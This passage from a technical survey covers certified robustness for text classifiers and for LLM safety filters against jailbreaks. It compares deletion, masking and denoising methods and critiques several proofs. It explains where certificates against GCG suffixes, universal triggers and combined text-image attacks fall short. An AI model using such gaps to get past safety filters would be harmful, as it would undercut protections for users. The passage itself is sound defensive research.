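These losses are small for classifiers that see a tenth of each text at a time. The radii are also small. Six edits are less than 3% of an average email, and eight are about 2% of an average SatNews article. Half of the texts have a radius no larger than the median, and some have no certificate.

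### The theorem's limit and the classifier's limit

On SpamAssassin and LUN, the median radius equals the ceiling of 6, so a better base classifier could not raise it. On IMDB, the median is 2 out of a possible 6, so the base classifier is the limiting factor.

Solving the radius formula for the vote share shows that a radius of 6 for an email requires at least 97% of the damaged copies to vote for the winning answer. A radius of 2 for a film review corresponds to a vote share between 69% and 77%.

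Raising the deletion rate lifts the ceiling, and Huang and colleagues tested rates from 50% to 99%. These are the median radii for five of them:

| | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 1 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 68 |
| AG News | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| IMDB | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| SpamAssassin | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| LUN | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 19 |
| SatNews | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 16 |

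The median of 6 for spam therefore depends partly on the reported rate. At 95%, the median rises to 10 and accuracy on clean emails stays at 97.8%. The ceiling at that rate is 13, so beyond this point the classifier is the limit for spam as well.

Smoothed classifiers can guarantee their predictions against one edit with almost no loss of accuracy. At a 60% deletion rate, every dataset reaches the maximum guarantee of one edit. At that rate, the smoothed classifiers were more accurate than ordinary RoBERTa on four of the five datasets, by as much as 2.3 points on SatNews, and 0.3 points less accurate on IMDB. Training on many damaged versions of each text may make the model rely less on a few words, or the vote may cancel out some of its mistakes. The experiments don't separate these two effects.

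At the other extreme, a 99% rate leaves an average of two words per email. The smoothed classifier still classified 84% of emails correctly, with a median radius of 25. On AG News, the same rate leaves about two thirds of the copies blank, and accuracy fell to 25%, the same as guessing among four topics.

### Why sentiment suffers more than spam

The average IMDB review is as long as the average SpamAssassin email, so text length can't explain why IMDB has a much smaller radius. Huang and colleagues suggest that the evidence for sentiment is concentrated in a few places. A review's sentiment may depend on a single adjective or the word "not", while a false news story usually differs from a true one throughout.

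A simple model shows how quickly the radius shrinks when few words indicate the answer. Suppose a classifier answers correctly whenever at least one telling word survives, and otherwise guesses between two answers. At a 90% deletion rate, a text with three telling words keeps at least one of them in 27% of copies, which gives a vote share of about 64% and a radius of 1. A text with 40 telling words keeps at least one in 98.5% of copies and reaches the maximum radius of 6. The vote shares for a typical IMDB review match what this model gives for five to seven telling words, although real reviews also contain words that suggest the wrong answer, which the model leaves out.

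Disrupted word order seems to be a much smaller problem. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on IMDB reviews with all the words shuffled, and the smoothed classifier correctly classified and certified 91.8% of its 500 test reviews. An ordinary BERT classifier was 91.5% accurate on intact reviews. The words in most reviews are evidently enough to identify the verdict, even in random order.

Deletion reduces accuracy more when the classifier has to make finer distinctions. In *AdaptDel*, a follow-up to CERT-ED, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) tested the same deletion method on Yelp reviews, which the classifier has to sort into five levels of sentiment. Accuracy on clean text fell from 69.3% to 58.6% at a 90% deletion rate, about twice the loss on IMDB. The mean radius was 0.75 and the median was zero. The few words that survive may show that a customer was pleased, but not whether they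 gave four stars or five.

### Counting certified texts

RanMASK and CERT-ED are hard to compare by radius, because RanMASK counts only substitutions while CERT-ED also counts insertions and deletions. Huang and colleagues therefore compare their certified cardinality, the number of different texts within the radius. With a vocabulary of 50,265 words, a 228-word email has about 11.5 million variants with one word substituted, and also allowing a single insertion or deletion roughly doubles that number. Each further edit multiplies the count by millions, adding about seven zeros.

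Counting certified texts makes modest differences between methods look enormous. On SatNews, CERT-ED certifies up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts as RanMASK at the same accuracy, but this corresponds to a difference of only one or two edits. On SpamAssassin at a 90% rate, both methods have a median radius of 6, yet CERT-ED's count is about 15 times as large because six edits of any kind can produce more texts than six substitutions can.

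CERT-ED had higher clean accuracy and certified cardinality than RanMASK on the four datasets with longer texts, when each method used its highlighted rate. At 95% masking, RanMASK was no better than chance on IMDB, with an accuracy of 50%. Huang and colleagues suspect that so many mask symbols confuse the base classifier. CERT-ED took 3.3 seconds to certify an IMDB review, compared with 13.3 for RanMASK.

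Masking was better on the short texts of AG News. At a 90% rate, RanMASK had a median radius of 4 and an accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 3 and 91.7% for CERT-ED. Most of this difference is not visible at the highlighted rate of 80%, where both methods have a median radius of 2. Masks preserve the length of a news item and the positions of its remaining words, which probably helps when only four words are left.

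### Deletion rates that depend on length

A fixed deletion rate affects short and long texts very differently. At 95%, a 100-word email keeps five words on average and a 1,000-word email keeps 50. The short one may become unreadable, while the long one could have lost many more words, which would have allowed a larger radius. CERT-ED's results on AG News show a difference even within a narrow range of lengths. At a 90% rate, the certified cardinality corresponds to a median radius of about 2 for the shortest quarter of the texts, which average 27 words, and about 4 for the longest quarter, which average 51.

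AdaptDel sets the deletion rate for a text of n words to

β(n) = max(β_min, 1 − k/n),

where β_min is a minimum rate and k is the number of words to keep on average. Huang and colleagues choose k so that a text of average length gets the minimum rate. With β_min = 90% and k = 23, as on IMDB, a 230-word review loses 90% of its words, a 460-word review 95% and a 920-word review 97.5%. Shorter reviews also lose 90%, because a lower rate could leave them with no certificate.

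The variable rate complicates the proof because an attacker who inserts a word makes the text longer, which slightly raises the deletion rate. The original and attacked texts can still produce the same damaged copy, but the ratio of their probabilities of doing so now depends on the copy's length. If an attacker inserts one word into a 230-word text and the deletion rate is fixed at 90%, the attacked text is 0.9 times as likely as the original to produce any given copy without the inserted word. With AdaptDel, the ratio is about 0.96 for a 10-word copy, 0.90 for a 23-word copy and 0.83 for a 40-word copy.

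If the attack makes long copies less likely, the worst base classifier is right mainly on long copies, so the winning answer loses as many votes as possible. Huang and colleagues bound this loss by sorting the copies by length and assigning the known vote share to them in order, starting from the end where the attack causes the largest loss. This is another version of the knapsack problem.

A variable rate also requires checking more kinds of attack. With a fixed rate, the bound is always lowest when every edit is a substitution, so only that case needs checking. With a variable rate, the method checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to a given radius, and increases the radius until one combination fails. There are only 28 combinations for six edits and 91 for twelve. The method doesn't need to check particular words, because the bound depends only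 on the lengths of the two texts and of their longest common subsequence. Calculating the radius takes less than 5% of the total running time, and nearly all the rest goes to running the base classifier.

A second version, AdaptDel+, drops the formula and sorts texts into groups by length. For each group, a search on training texts finds the average number of words to keep that gives the largest radius at a required certified accuracy, such as 75%. The base classifier trains on texts with deletion rates between 70% and 99%, since the final rates aren't yet known. The search took 8 to 12 hours per dataset on one graphics processor, but needs to run only once.

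Huang and colleagues report an increase of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median certified cardinality. Each edit accounts for about seven orders of magnitude, so the largest increase would add four or five edits, raising the median radius on SpamAssassin and LUN from 6 to 10 or 11. The gain looks different when compared with CERT-ED's own results at a fixed rate of 95%. The counts below are powers of ten, so 38.7 means about 10³⁸·⁷ texts.

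| Method | Spam, clean accuracy | Spam, median count | LUN, clean accuracy | LUN, median count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-ED, 90% | 97.8% | 38.7 | 98.2% | 37.7 |
| AdaptDel, at least 90% | 97.7% | 38.8 | 97.9% | 38.9 |
| CERT-ED, 95% | 97.8% | 67.0 | 96.1% | 61.4 |
| AdaptDel, at least 95% | 97.7% | 69.8 | 96.2% | 65.7 |
| AdaptDel+ | 96.9% | 72.7 | 95.1% | 66.9 |

The gain of 30 orders of magnitude comes from comparing AdaptDel+ with CERT-ED at a 90% deletion rate. Raising CERT-ED's fixed rate to 95% achieves about four fifths of that gain, with higher accuracy than AdaptDel+ on both datasets. Most of the improvement therefore comes from deleting more words, not from adapting the rate to the text's length. Comparing AdaptDel with CERT-ED at 95% isolates the effect of adapting the rate, which raises the median by less than one edit.

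The mean radius is a fairer measure than the median for a method designed for unusually long texts. AdaptDel with a minimum rate of 90% raised the mean on all four datasets, by 14% to 32%. On IMDB it rose from 2.35 to 2.86, mostly because of the longest quarter of the reviews. AdaptDel+ more than doubled the mean on SpamAssassin and LUN, but left it almost unchanged on Yelp and reduced Yelp accuracy by another two points. A spam filter that handles both one-line messages and long newsletters would probably benefit more than a classifier of news items that are all about the same length.

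### Accuracy under attack

Huang and colleagues also attacked their classifiers, which voted over only 100 copies of each text to save time. The attacks may change more words than any certificate covers, so they test whether smoothing helps beyond the certified radius. TextFooler, a program that replaces important words with similar ones, lowered the accuracy of ordinary RoBERTa to 8% on IMDB and 36% on SpamAssassin. Under the same attack, CERT-ED scored 54% and 95%, and RanMASK 53% and 94%. CERT-ED was more accurate than RanMASK on every dataset under each of the three attacks that substitute words or alter characters.

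RanMASK has no guarantee against insertions but, surprisingly, it was more accurate than CERT-ED in two tests with attacks that can insert words. It kept 81.9% accuracy on IMDB under BAE-I, compared with 71.1% for CERT-ED, and 77.3% on AG News under Clare, compared with 67.9%.

RanMASK's slower speed may explain this. Each attack had ten minutes per text, and running out of time counted as a successful defence, so a slower classifier faced fewer attempts. On AG News, Clare averaged 4,253 queries to RanMASK and 8,891 to CERT-ED. In the follow-up experiments with AdaptDel, Huang and colleagues allowed two hours per text and at most 3,000 queries. RanMASK's lead on IMDB then disappeared. It scored 68.0% under both attacks, while CERT-ED scored 69.0% under BAE-I and 67.5% under Clare. Differences this small mean little because they used only 200 texts per dataset.

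AdaptDel has larger certified radii than CERT-ED but was about as accurate under attack in the same tests, scoring 66.0% under BAE-I and 66.5% under Clare. A larger radius means that more attacks are guaranteed to fail, but many of those attacks would have failed anyway.

### The dispute over Text-CRS

Text-CRS, by Zhang and colleagues, claimed guarantees against insertions and deletions before CERT-ED appeared. With BERT, it reports certified accuracies of 84.0% to 94.4% for insertions and 88.6% to 94.6% for deletions. Huang and colleagues left it out of their comparison in CERT-ED, arguing that its certificates guarantee nothing about edit distance for texts longer than two words.

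The disagreement arises from how Text-CRS measures an edit. It pads or cuts every text to a fixed length and represents each word by its embedding. An insertion then moves words to new positions and replaces the embedding that drops off the end with that of the inserted word. The certificate sets separate limits on the total number of places that all words move and on the distance between embeddings.

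Neither limit translates directly into a number of words. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an embedding radius of 2 lets BERT withstand about 53% of random insertions drawn from the five nearest words, but only 11% of those drawn from the fifty nearest. The embedding guarantee therefore depends on which word an attacker inserts, whereas an edit-distance guarantee holds for any word in the vocabulary.

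Deleting one word can cause more movement than the certificate allows. Suppose a text fills all 40 available positions and an attacker deletes its first word. The other 39 words each move forward one place, and the padding that replaces the deleted word moves 39 places to the end, for a total of 78 places. By the formula in Text-CRS, the limit can't exceed 40 places even if the vote is unanimous. In general, deleting the first word of a text that fills all n positions causes 2(n − 1) places of movement. The limit is at most n, so the certificate can cover the deletion only if n is 2 or less.

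This is the worst case, which an edit-distance certificate has to cover. If the attacker deletes a word with only ten words after it, the total movement is 20 places, which a certificate based on a strong vote would cover. A radius of zero means that at least one single-word edit falls outside the certificate, though others may fall inside it.

Part of the original Text-CRS proof may also resolve the objection. For insertions and deletions, the method shuffles all the words in every copy. A complete shuffle makes every order equally likely, whatever the starting order, so moving words beforehand can't affect the vote. Zhang and colleagues use this fact to combine their two limits, but it also seems to imply that the limit on movement is unnecessary. If so, a deletion certificate would depend only on how many words the attacker removes, and the argument for a zero radius would fail.

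The same reasoning doesn't work for insertions, because shuffling makes positions irrelevant but doesn't remove the limit on embedding distance. Huang and colleagues calculate that the embedding radii reported for Text-CRS are smaller than the distance between the two most dissimilar words in the vocabulary. An attacker who can insert any word can therefore choose one that the certificate doesn't cover.

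## Certification benchmarks: large language models not trained on damaged text

The classifiers in the previous section could still classify texts with most of the words missing because researchers had fine-tuned them on damaged copies. People who use a large language model through a company's interface usually can't fine-tune it this way, so they have to smooth the model as it is. Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2023 with Alpaca, an open model that follows written instructions. Without smoothing, Alpaca correctly classified 89.0% of film-review sentences from SST-2 and 85.0% of news items from AG News. RanMASK, which masks words and takes a vote, lowered those figures to 84.0% and 82.0%. The much smaller RoBERTa, fine-tuned on masked text, had reached 92.4% on AG News with nine words in ten masked.

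### Repairing each copy before the vote

Zhang and colleagues' SelfDenoise method adds a repair step. It masks some words at random, then prompts the model to fill the gaps so that the sentence is fluent and keeps its meaning. The same model classifies the repaired sentence, and the final prediction is the most common answer over many copies. The instructions include a few worked examples and the method requires no training, but the repair roughly doubles the number of model runs.

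The table compares accuracy on clean text with accuracy under DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words. In this test, the attack could change up to 10% of the words.

| Method | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca alone | 89.0% | 52.0% | 85.0% | 58.5% |
| RanMASK | 84.0% | 52.5% | 82.0% | 58.0% |
| SelfDenoise | 90.0% | 64.5% | 84.0% | 70.0% |

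Masking and voting without repair gave Alpaca almost no protection against this attack. With repair, accuracy under attack rose by about 12 points on both datasets, while accuracy on clean text fell little or not at all.

The certificates improved less than these figures suggest. For changes to 5% of the words, Zhang and colleagues report certified accuracy 11.5% higher than RanMASK's on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News. These seem to be relative increases, like their other percentages. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) later compared the two methods on GPT-3.5, measuring the radius in words. Repair raised the average radius from 1.24 to 1.38 on SST-2 and from 2.78 to 3.08 on AG News. Both methods also use RanMASK's correction factor, which can overstate the radius, so the proven values may be lower.

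Filling a gap can change the meaning of a sentence. If the mask covers "not" in "the film was not good", the model may well write "very". The repaired copy then counts as a vote for the wrong answer and shows no sign of damage. The risk grows with the masking rate, because fewer words are left to constrain the guess. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, therefore have the model fill the gaps only when the masking rate is below 60%. Above that rate, they remove the masks and classify the remaining words.

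Ji and colleagues also tested SelfDenoise on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, but they didn't certify the results. They used prompts that had already defeated an unprotected Vicuna-13B, some of them produced by GCG, a program that searches for effective nonsense suffixes. At a 30% masking rate, the model refused all the GCG prompts when the masked text was repaired and 86% when it wasn't. Repair made little difference against PAIR, an attack that revises its prompts against the defended model, with 68% refused with repair and 66% without. Ji and colleagues counted only explicit refusals as successes, so if the model said it couldn't understand a garbled prompt, that counted as a failure. This measure favours methods that repair the text.

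### Why the guarantee survives the repair

The masking proof holds for any base classifier, so we can treat the denoiser and the model behind it as a single classifier. When the masks hide all the attacker's changes, the denoiser receives the same masked copy as it would without the attack. A bad denoiser can lower the clean vote share, and therefore the certified radius, but it can't invalidate the theorem.

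This argument requires the denoiser to see only the damaged copy. If it could look up the hidden words, the attacker's changes could influence the repair even when the masks covered them. The denoiser may make random choices, as long as their probabilities depend only on the damaged copy. If the model changes after certification, the measured vote share no longer applies, and the user has to sample again.

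### Synonyms and clusters

CluCERT replaces the language model's guesses with synonyms from a dictionary and from lists of similar words. It first uses a language model to rank the words by importance and keeps only a fixed number of them. It then swaps random words for synonyms, groups the resulting copies by meaning, and counts votes only from the largest group. Wang and colleagues tested it with GPT-3.5, using 2,000 examples from each dataset and 1,000 copies of each example. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems.

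| Average reported radius, in words | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT produced the copies in about a seventh of the time SelfDenoise needed, because looking up a synonym doesn't require running a language model. It was also somewhat harder to attack. On AG News, with Vicuna as the model, the attack program TextBugger succeeded 29.8% of the time against CluCERT and 34.4% of the time against SelfDenoise.

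CluCERT's certified radii rest on assumptions that its method doesn't seem to meet. The proof requires the original and attacked texts to produce identical copies whenever the procedure replaces all the changed words. That works if the replacement depends only on the masked sentence, but CluCERT appears to choose synonyms of the hidden word itself. If an attacker changes "good" to "awful", the copies still differ, because "good" is replaced with words like "fine" and "awful" with words like "terrible".

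The average radius of 1.16 on mathematics means that some problems have a radius of at least 2. The formula covers arbitrary substitutions, so the model would still give the old answer if someone changed any two numbers in such a problem. A guarantee limited to synonyms would make more sense, but the theorem would then have to include that restriction.

Clustering can also make an answer look safer than it is. Suppose 600 of 1,000 copies vote "positive" and the other 400 vote "negative". If the largest cluster contains all 600 positive copies and 50 negative ones, the filtered vote is 92% positive. If an attack can affect 20% of the copies, subtracting 20 points leaves 72%, and the answer looks safe. But the attack could change 200 of the positive copies to "negative" and move them into the other cluster. That cluster would then be the largest, with 550 copies all voting "negative", and the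 answer would change. Wang and colleagues prove that clustering enlarges the radius if it raises the winner's share, but their proof applies the bound for unfiltered votes to filtered ones.

The radius counts changes to the shortened text, but a single change to the user's text could alter the ranking and so replace several of the words that remain. Wang and colleagues estimate their correction factor from the clean vote share, as RanMASK does, with the same risk of overstating the radius.

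CR-UTP (Qian Lou and colleagues, 2024) addresses universal triggers, which are phrases that change a model's answer on almost any input. The masks have to hide the trigger, which requires heavy masking. CR-UTP searches for task instructions that keep the model accurate on heavily masked text and combines several of them. A valid certificate for arbitrary substitutions already covers any trigger that fits within the radius, so better instructions help by raising the vote share.

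### Certifying detectors of harmful prompts

Chen and colleagues applied the bounds from their knapsack argument to safety detectors, which decide whether a user's request is harmful. They made each detector by instructing an existing language model to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and to call unclear requests safe. The test set was 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. They masked or randomly replaced 10% of the tokens in each copy, and a diffusion language model repaired the copy before the detector read it. These are the average certified radii in tokens, for substitutions anywhere in the request:

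| Detector | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

All four models date from 2024 or earlier. Better detectors could raise the averages, but each additional token is much harder to certify than the last. At a 10% masking rate, about one copy in 10 can look harmless for a radius of 1, one in 100 for a radius of 2, and one in 1,000 for a radius of 3.

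Heavier masking made the results worse. The average for Llama-3-8B fell from 1.82 at a 10% rate to 0.94 at 50% and 0.12 at 90%. With fine-tuned spam filters, by contrast, the radius grew as the deletion rate rose to 99%. Those filters classified emails of over 200 words. An AdvBench request averages about 16 tokens, so masking half of it will often hide the word that makes it harmful.

The choice of denoiser mattered as much as the choice of detector. When Chen and colleagues used Llama-3-8B to repair text for its own detector, every certified radius was zero, because the model often returned irrelevant text or nothing. Vicuna did no better and frequently repeated its instructions. Self-denoising had worked for Alpaca on reviews and news, but it evidently doesn't work for every model and task. GPT-4o denoised masked text well and raised the average certified radius for the Llama-3 detector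 to 2.76. Chen and colleagues had to rewrite its instructions several times, because it at first refused to restore some of the harmful requests.

GPT-4o did worse than the diffusion model on randomly replaced tokens, with an average of 1.42 compared with 1.54. Without masks to show which words were wrong, it changed too many words and often turned a harmful request into a harmless one. The diffusion model can make the same kind of mistake, and in one example it changed a request to "hack into" a corporate network into one to "log into" it.

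### A threshold of 0.000046

Instead of a majority vote, these certificates use the very low threshold described earlier, which is about one harmful-looking copy in 22,000. At a 10% masking rate, the proof guarantees even a perfect detector at most 10% of the vote after one substitution, so any threshold of 0.1 or more rules out a certificate altogether. Chen and colleagues show the effect on average radii with masking for three of the detectors:

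| Decision threshold | Average radius |
|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues chose the lowest threshold by testing harmless questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat assistants. If none of 100,000 damaged copies of a question looks harmful, the true share of copies that do is below 0.000046 with 99% confidence. As they point out, they used the same questions to set the threshold, so the absence of false alarms is not an independent test and is only weak evidence about other prompts.

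The repair step could cause false alarms by itself. For example, if the harmless request is "write a tutorial on how to make a cake", a 10% masking rate hides "cake" in a tenth of the copies. If the denoiser fills that gap with "bomb" once in 2,000 attempts, about one copy in 20,000 looks harmful, which is enough for the detector to flag the request. Innocent questions about poisons or weapons are presumably more likely to be flagged by mistake.

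A low threshold also increases the computation the detector needs, because each sample has to be large enough to include very rare harmful-looking copies. If an attack reduces the share of these copies to just above the threshold, the detector has to repair and classify about 100,000 copies for a 99% chance that even one looks harmful.

Certification used a million copies of every request, and the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight H800 graphics processors. Chen and colleagues recalculated the average radius from the same success rates and found that 100,000 copies would have left it unchanged at 1.64, while 10,000 would have lowered it to 1.39.

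### Changes confined to the end of a prompt

Many jailbreaks leave the harmful request intact and add a suffix, so Chen and colleagues also certified against a narrower kind of attack. They left the first ten tokens of each request undamaged, added 20 repetitions of a padding string, and masked or replaced tokens throughout the rest. The table shows results for the Llama-3-8B detector, with the largest radius that a unanimous vote could certify under masking.

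| Rate of damage | Ceiling for masking | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 3.87 | 3.72 |
| 25% | 7 | 6.57 | 6.41 |
| 50% | 14 | 12.35 | 11.47 |
| 100% | None | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The averages are close to the ceilings, so they depend mainly on the rate and the threshold, and a better detector would raise them only slightly. At a rate of 100%, the detector receives only the first ten tokens. Changes to later tokens cannot affect its output, so the radius is infinite, but the detector is useless for any request whose harmful part comes later.

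The attacker is not allowed to change the first ten tokens, which is a strong restriction when the average request has about 16. The radius also counts substitutions in a region of fixed length, so it doesn't certify robustness to an added suffix of that many tokens. The GCG suffixes in these experiments had 20 tokens, about three times the radius at Chen and colleagues' default rate of 25%.

A very large radius wouldn't be desirable. Chen and colleagues give the example of a request for bomb-making instructions followed by "Do not answer this". The addition arguably makes the prompt harmless, but a detector with a large enough certified radius would have to keep flagging it.

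### Checking every shortened prompt

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler guarantee for suffixes, which needs no random damage or vote. Its procedure, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the prompt as received, then with one token cut from the end, then two, and so on up to a chosen limit. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker adds six nonsense tokens to the end of a harmful request, cutting six tokens restores the original request, so the procedure catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the request on its own.

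The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. A filter based on Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 AdvBench prompts. DistilBERT, a small model that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned for the purpose, detected all 120 of its test prompts. These rates hold for any added tokens up to the limit, but they don't cover an attacker who deletes or rewords part of the request.

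The work grows quickly if the attacker may add tokens in other places. For a 16-token request with 20 tokens added, the procedure has to check this many versions:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 55 billion |

With scattered additions, the DistilBERT filter took 0.32 seconds per harmless prompt for a limit of two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six.

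Every extra check is another chance to reject a harmless prompt. For example, removing the last word from "how do I build a bomb shelter" leaves a question that any filter should flag. In the tests with suffixes, the Llama 2 filter accepted over 97% of harmless prompts and DistilBERT over 98%. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when the attacker could insert a block of tokens anywhere, and Kumar and colleagues tested it only on blocks of up to 12 tokens. DistilBERT still accepted 98.3% of harmless prompts at 30 tokens, probably because its training included shortened versions of harmless prompts. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, and many were as innocuous as a request to describe the life of Marie Curie, so real users' prompts would probably cause more false alarms.

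Erase-and-check achieves long guarantees because a single flagged version is enough to reject a prompt. Kumar and colleagues calculate that a majority vote over the same shortened versions could certify suffixes of at most half the length, 10 tokens instead of 20. Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.000046 similarly makes a prompt easier to reject than to accept. Both methods certify only the "harmful" verdict, and their low bar for rejection causes more false alarms.

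### Training on prompts with hidden tokens

A developer who controls the model can train it on damaged prompts, as others have done with smaller classifiers. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They blocked attention to a random share of the user's tokens and trained the model to still give the correct safety label or refusal. They left the system prompt and chat template visible, assuming that an attacker can't alter them. They report that with 70% of the user's tokens visible, the success rate of the GCG attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2% and the average certified radius was 14.6 tokens.

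The proof doesn't support that radius. Let ρ be the probability that a damaged copy hides all the changed tokens. The last step of the proof requires the winner's lead over the runner-up to exceed 2(1 − ρ), but the threshold in the theorem is 1 − 2ρ, which is lower by one. With 70% of the tokens visible, ρ is 0.3 for a single changed token, so the winner would need a lead above 1.4. Vote shares add up to 1, so no lead can exceed 1. The table compares the median radii that Cheng and colleagues report with the largest that their proof supports.

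| Tokens visible | Reported median radius | Largest radius from the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 8 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

The misprinted requirement can't explain all the reported values either. With 100,000 copies at 99.9% confidence, it would give a radius of at most 7 when 70% of the tokens are visible. Certified accuracy also varies with the attack (89.4% for GCG and 90.1% for another), although a certificate doesn't depend on any particular attack. Accuracy on harmless questions at the 70% setting is 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another, although Cheng and colleagues say both come from the same benchmark, MMLU.

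The low success rate of GCG is still evidence that the defence stops that attack. It doesn't show how much the training contributed, because Cheng and colleagues don't report results for the same smoothing on the untrained model. The training remains a reasonable idea, since a higher vote share enlarges any valid certificate. But at this level of masking, a majority vote can't certify even one token, however good the training is.

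### Text and images together

An image and a caption that are each harmless can be harmful together. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies safety filters for such pairs. The attacker may change up to d tokens and alter the image by a total distance of up to ε. The smoothed filter makes copies of the pair, each with randomly damaged tokens and Gaussian noise added to the image, and flags the pair if the share of copies classified as unsafe exceeds a low threshold.

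As in the knapsack argument, the proof ranks damaged copies by how much likelier the attack makes them. The ratio for a pair is the ratio for its text multiplied by the ratio for its image. Text alone gives only a few distinct ratios, with many ties. The image noise spreads these into a continuous range, so a single cut-off separates the copies that the worst classifier flags from the rest, and a simple numerical search finds it. For masking, the theorem of Delattre and colleagues reduces to

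attacked vote share ≥ β^d × Φ( Φ⁻¹( (p_A − 1 + β^d) / β^d ) − ε/σ ),

where β is the masking rate, σ is the strength of the image noise and Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a probability. The bound applies when p_A is above 1 − β^d.

Suppose the clean vote share is 95%, the masking rate is 25%, and the attacker can change one token and move the image by one σ. The vote share stays at or above 20% if only the token changes, and at or above 74% if only the image changes. Both exceed a threshold of 15%, so separate certificates would cover each attack. Changing both at once can leave as little as 11%, so the filter might miss the unsafe pair even though each change is within its own certified limit.

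The joint certificate needs independent noise in the text and the image, and a filter that still recognises the unsafe combination when both are damaged. It covers only attackers who stay within both the text limit and the image limit. Delattre and colleagues tested an alternative, which keeps random pieces of the text and image in each copy, on hateful memes whose text and image are harmless separately. The method certified none of the memes, however much of each part they kept, because too few copies looked unsafe.

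## Proofs: upper limits on what smoothing can certify for text

Most certificates for text cover only a few edits. A sharper proof, a better model or a different kind of noise might extend them to more edits. Mathematical limits apply to all three approaches, but each limit depends on assumptions that a defender could in principle avoid.

### What one vote share can prove

The masking certificate uses only one measurement of the base classifier, its clean vote share p_A. As the knapsack argument showed, no method can guarantee more from p_A alone, because some base classifier does exactly as badly as the certificate allows. For example, if 90% of the tokens are masked, the clean vote share is 95% and two words are substituted, the worst-case vote share is 76%.

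The proof by Chen and colleagues assumes that we know only p_A about the base classifier, which could otherwise be any function that gives texts a score between 0 and 1. Few real models behave like the worst function the proof allows. A masked copy of a 200-word email shows about 20 words, and it would be very strange for a classifier to change its answer whenever one of them was new. The worst case is more plausible for a short request in which one word determines whether the request is harmful.

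The same argument explains why images get larger certificates. With Gaussian noise, any noisy copy of the original image could also have come from the attacked image, so votes on every copy contribute to the certificate. With masking, a copy that shows a word the attacker has replaced can't come from the attacked text. At a masking rate of 10%, such copies make up 90% of the total after one substitution, so a vote share of 90% guarantees nothing about the prediction on the attacked text. Chen and colleagues point out that for images, a vote share of 60% can be enough to certify a large radius.

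### Learning more about the base classifier

Chen and colleagues suggest measuring the vote at several reference texts instead of one. Each extra measurement would rule out some of the strange classifiers that fit p_A. They leave this to future work and report no experiments.

With masking, extra votes can't help much. After an attack on d words, a share β^d of the copies hides all the changed positions, and the rest show at least one of the attacker's words. We can measure how the base classifier votes on the first group by using the original text or partly masked versions of it, but we can't measure its votes on the second group because the defender's copies never contain the attacker's words. The guarantee therefore can't exceed β^d. The ordinary certificate already gives p_A − (1 − β^d), which is lower by only 1 − p_A. In the example above, knowing all the votes in the first group could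 raise the guarantee from 76% to at most 81%.

To learn about the second group, the defender would need reference texts that contain the attacker's words, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 50,000 candidates for each position. Random replacement, by contrast, can turn any text into any other of the same length, so a vote at one reference text gives some information about all the others, though very little with a vocabulary this large.

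The calculation also becomes much harder. The masking certificate is a short formula when it uses one vote share, but with several it becomes a linear program with a variable for every possible damaged copy. A 40-token text has about a trillion masked copies. Sorting the copies by a single ratio no longer solves it, and Chen and colleagues don't yet have an efficient substitute. Each reference text would also need its own sample, which in their experiments meant a million runs of the denoiser and the detector.

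Another option is to assume that the base classifier is smooth, meaning that a small change to its input changes its score only a little. Suppose one changed word could never move the score by more than 0.3. At a masking rate of 25%, the changed word is visible in 75% of the copies, so the attack could lower a vote share of 95% by at most 22.5 percentage points, to 72.5%. The ordinary certificate guarantees only 20%.

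The figure of 0.3 is hard to prove for a real network. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, note that such constants are often intractable to compute and difficult to approximate. A base classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 can meet the assumption only if it gives every text of the same length the same answer. If two texts of the same length get different answers, we can turn one into the other a word at a time, and at some step changing a single word must flip the output.

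### Edits that change the right answer

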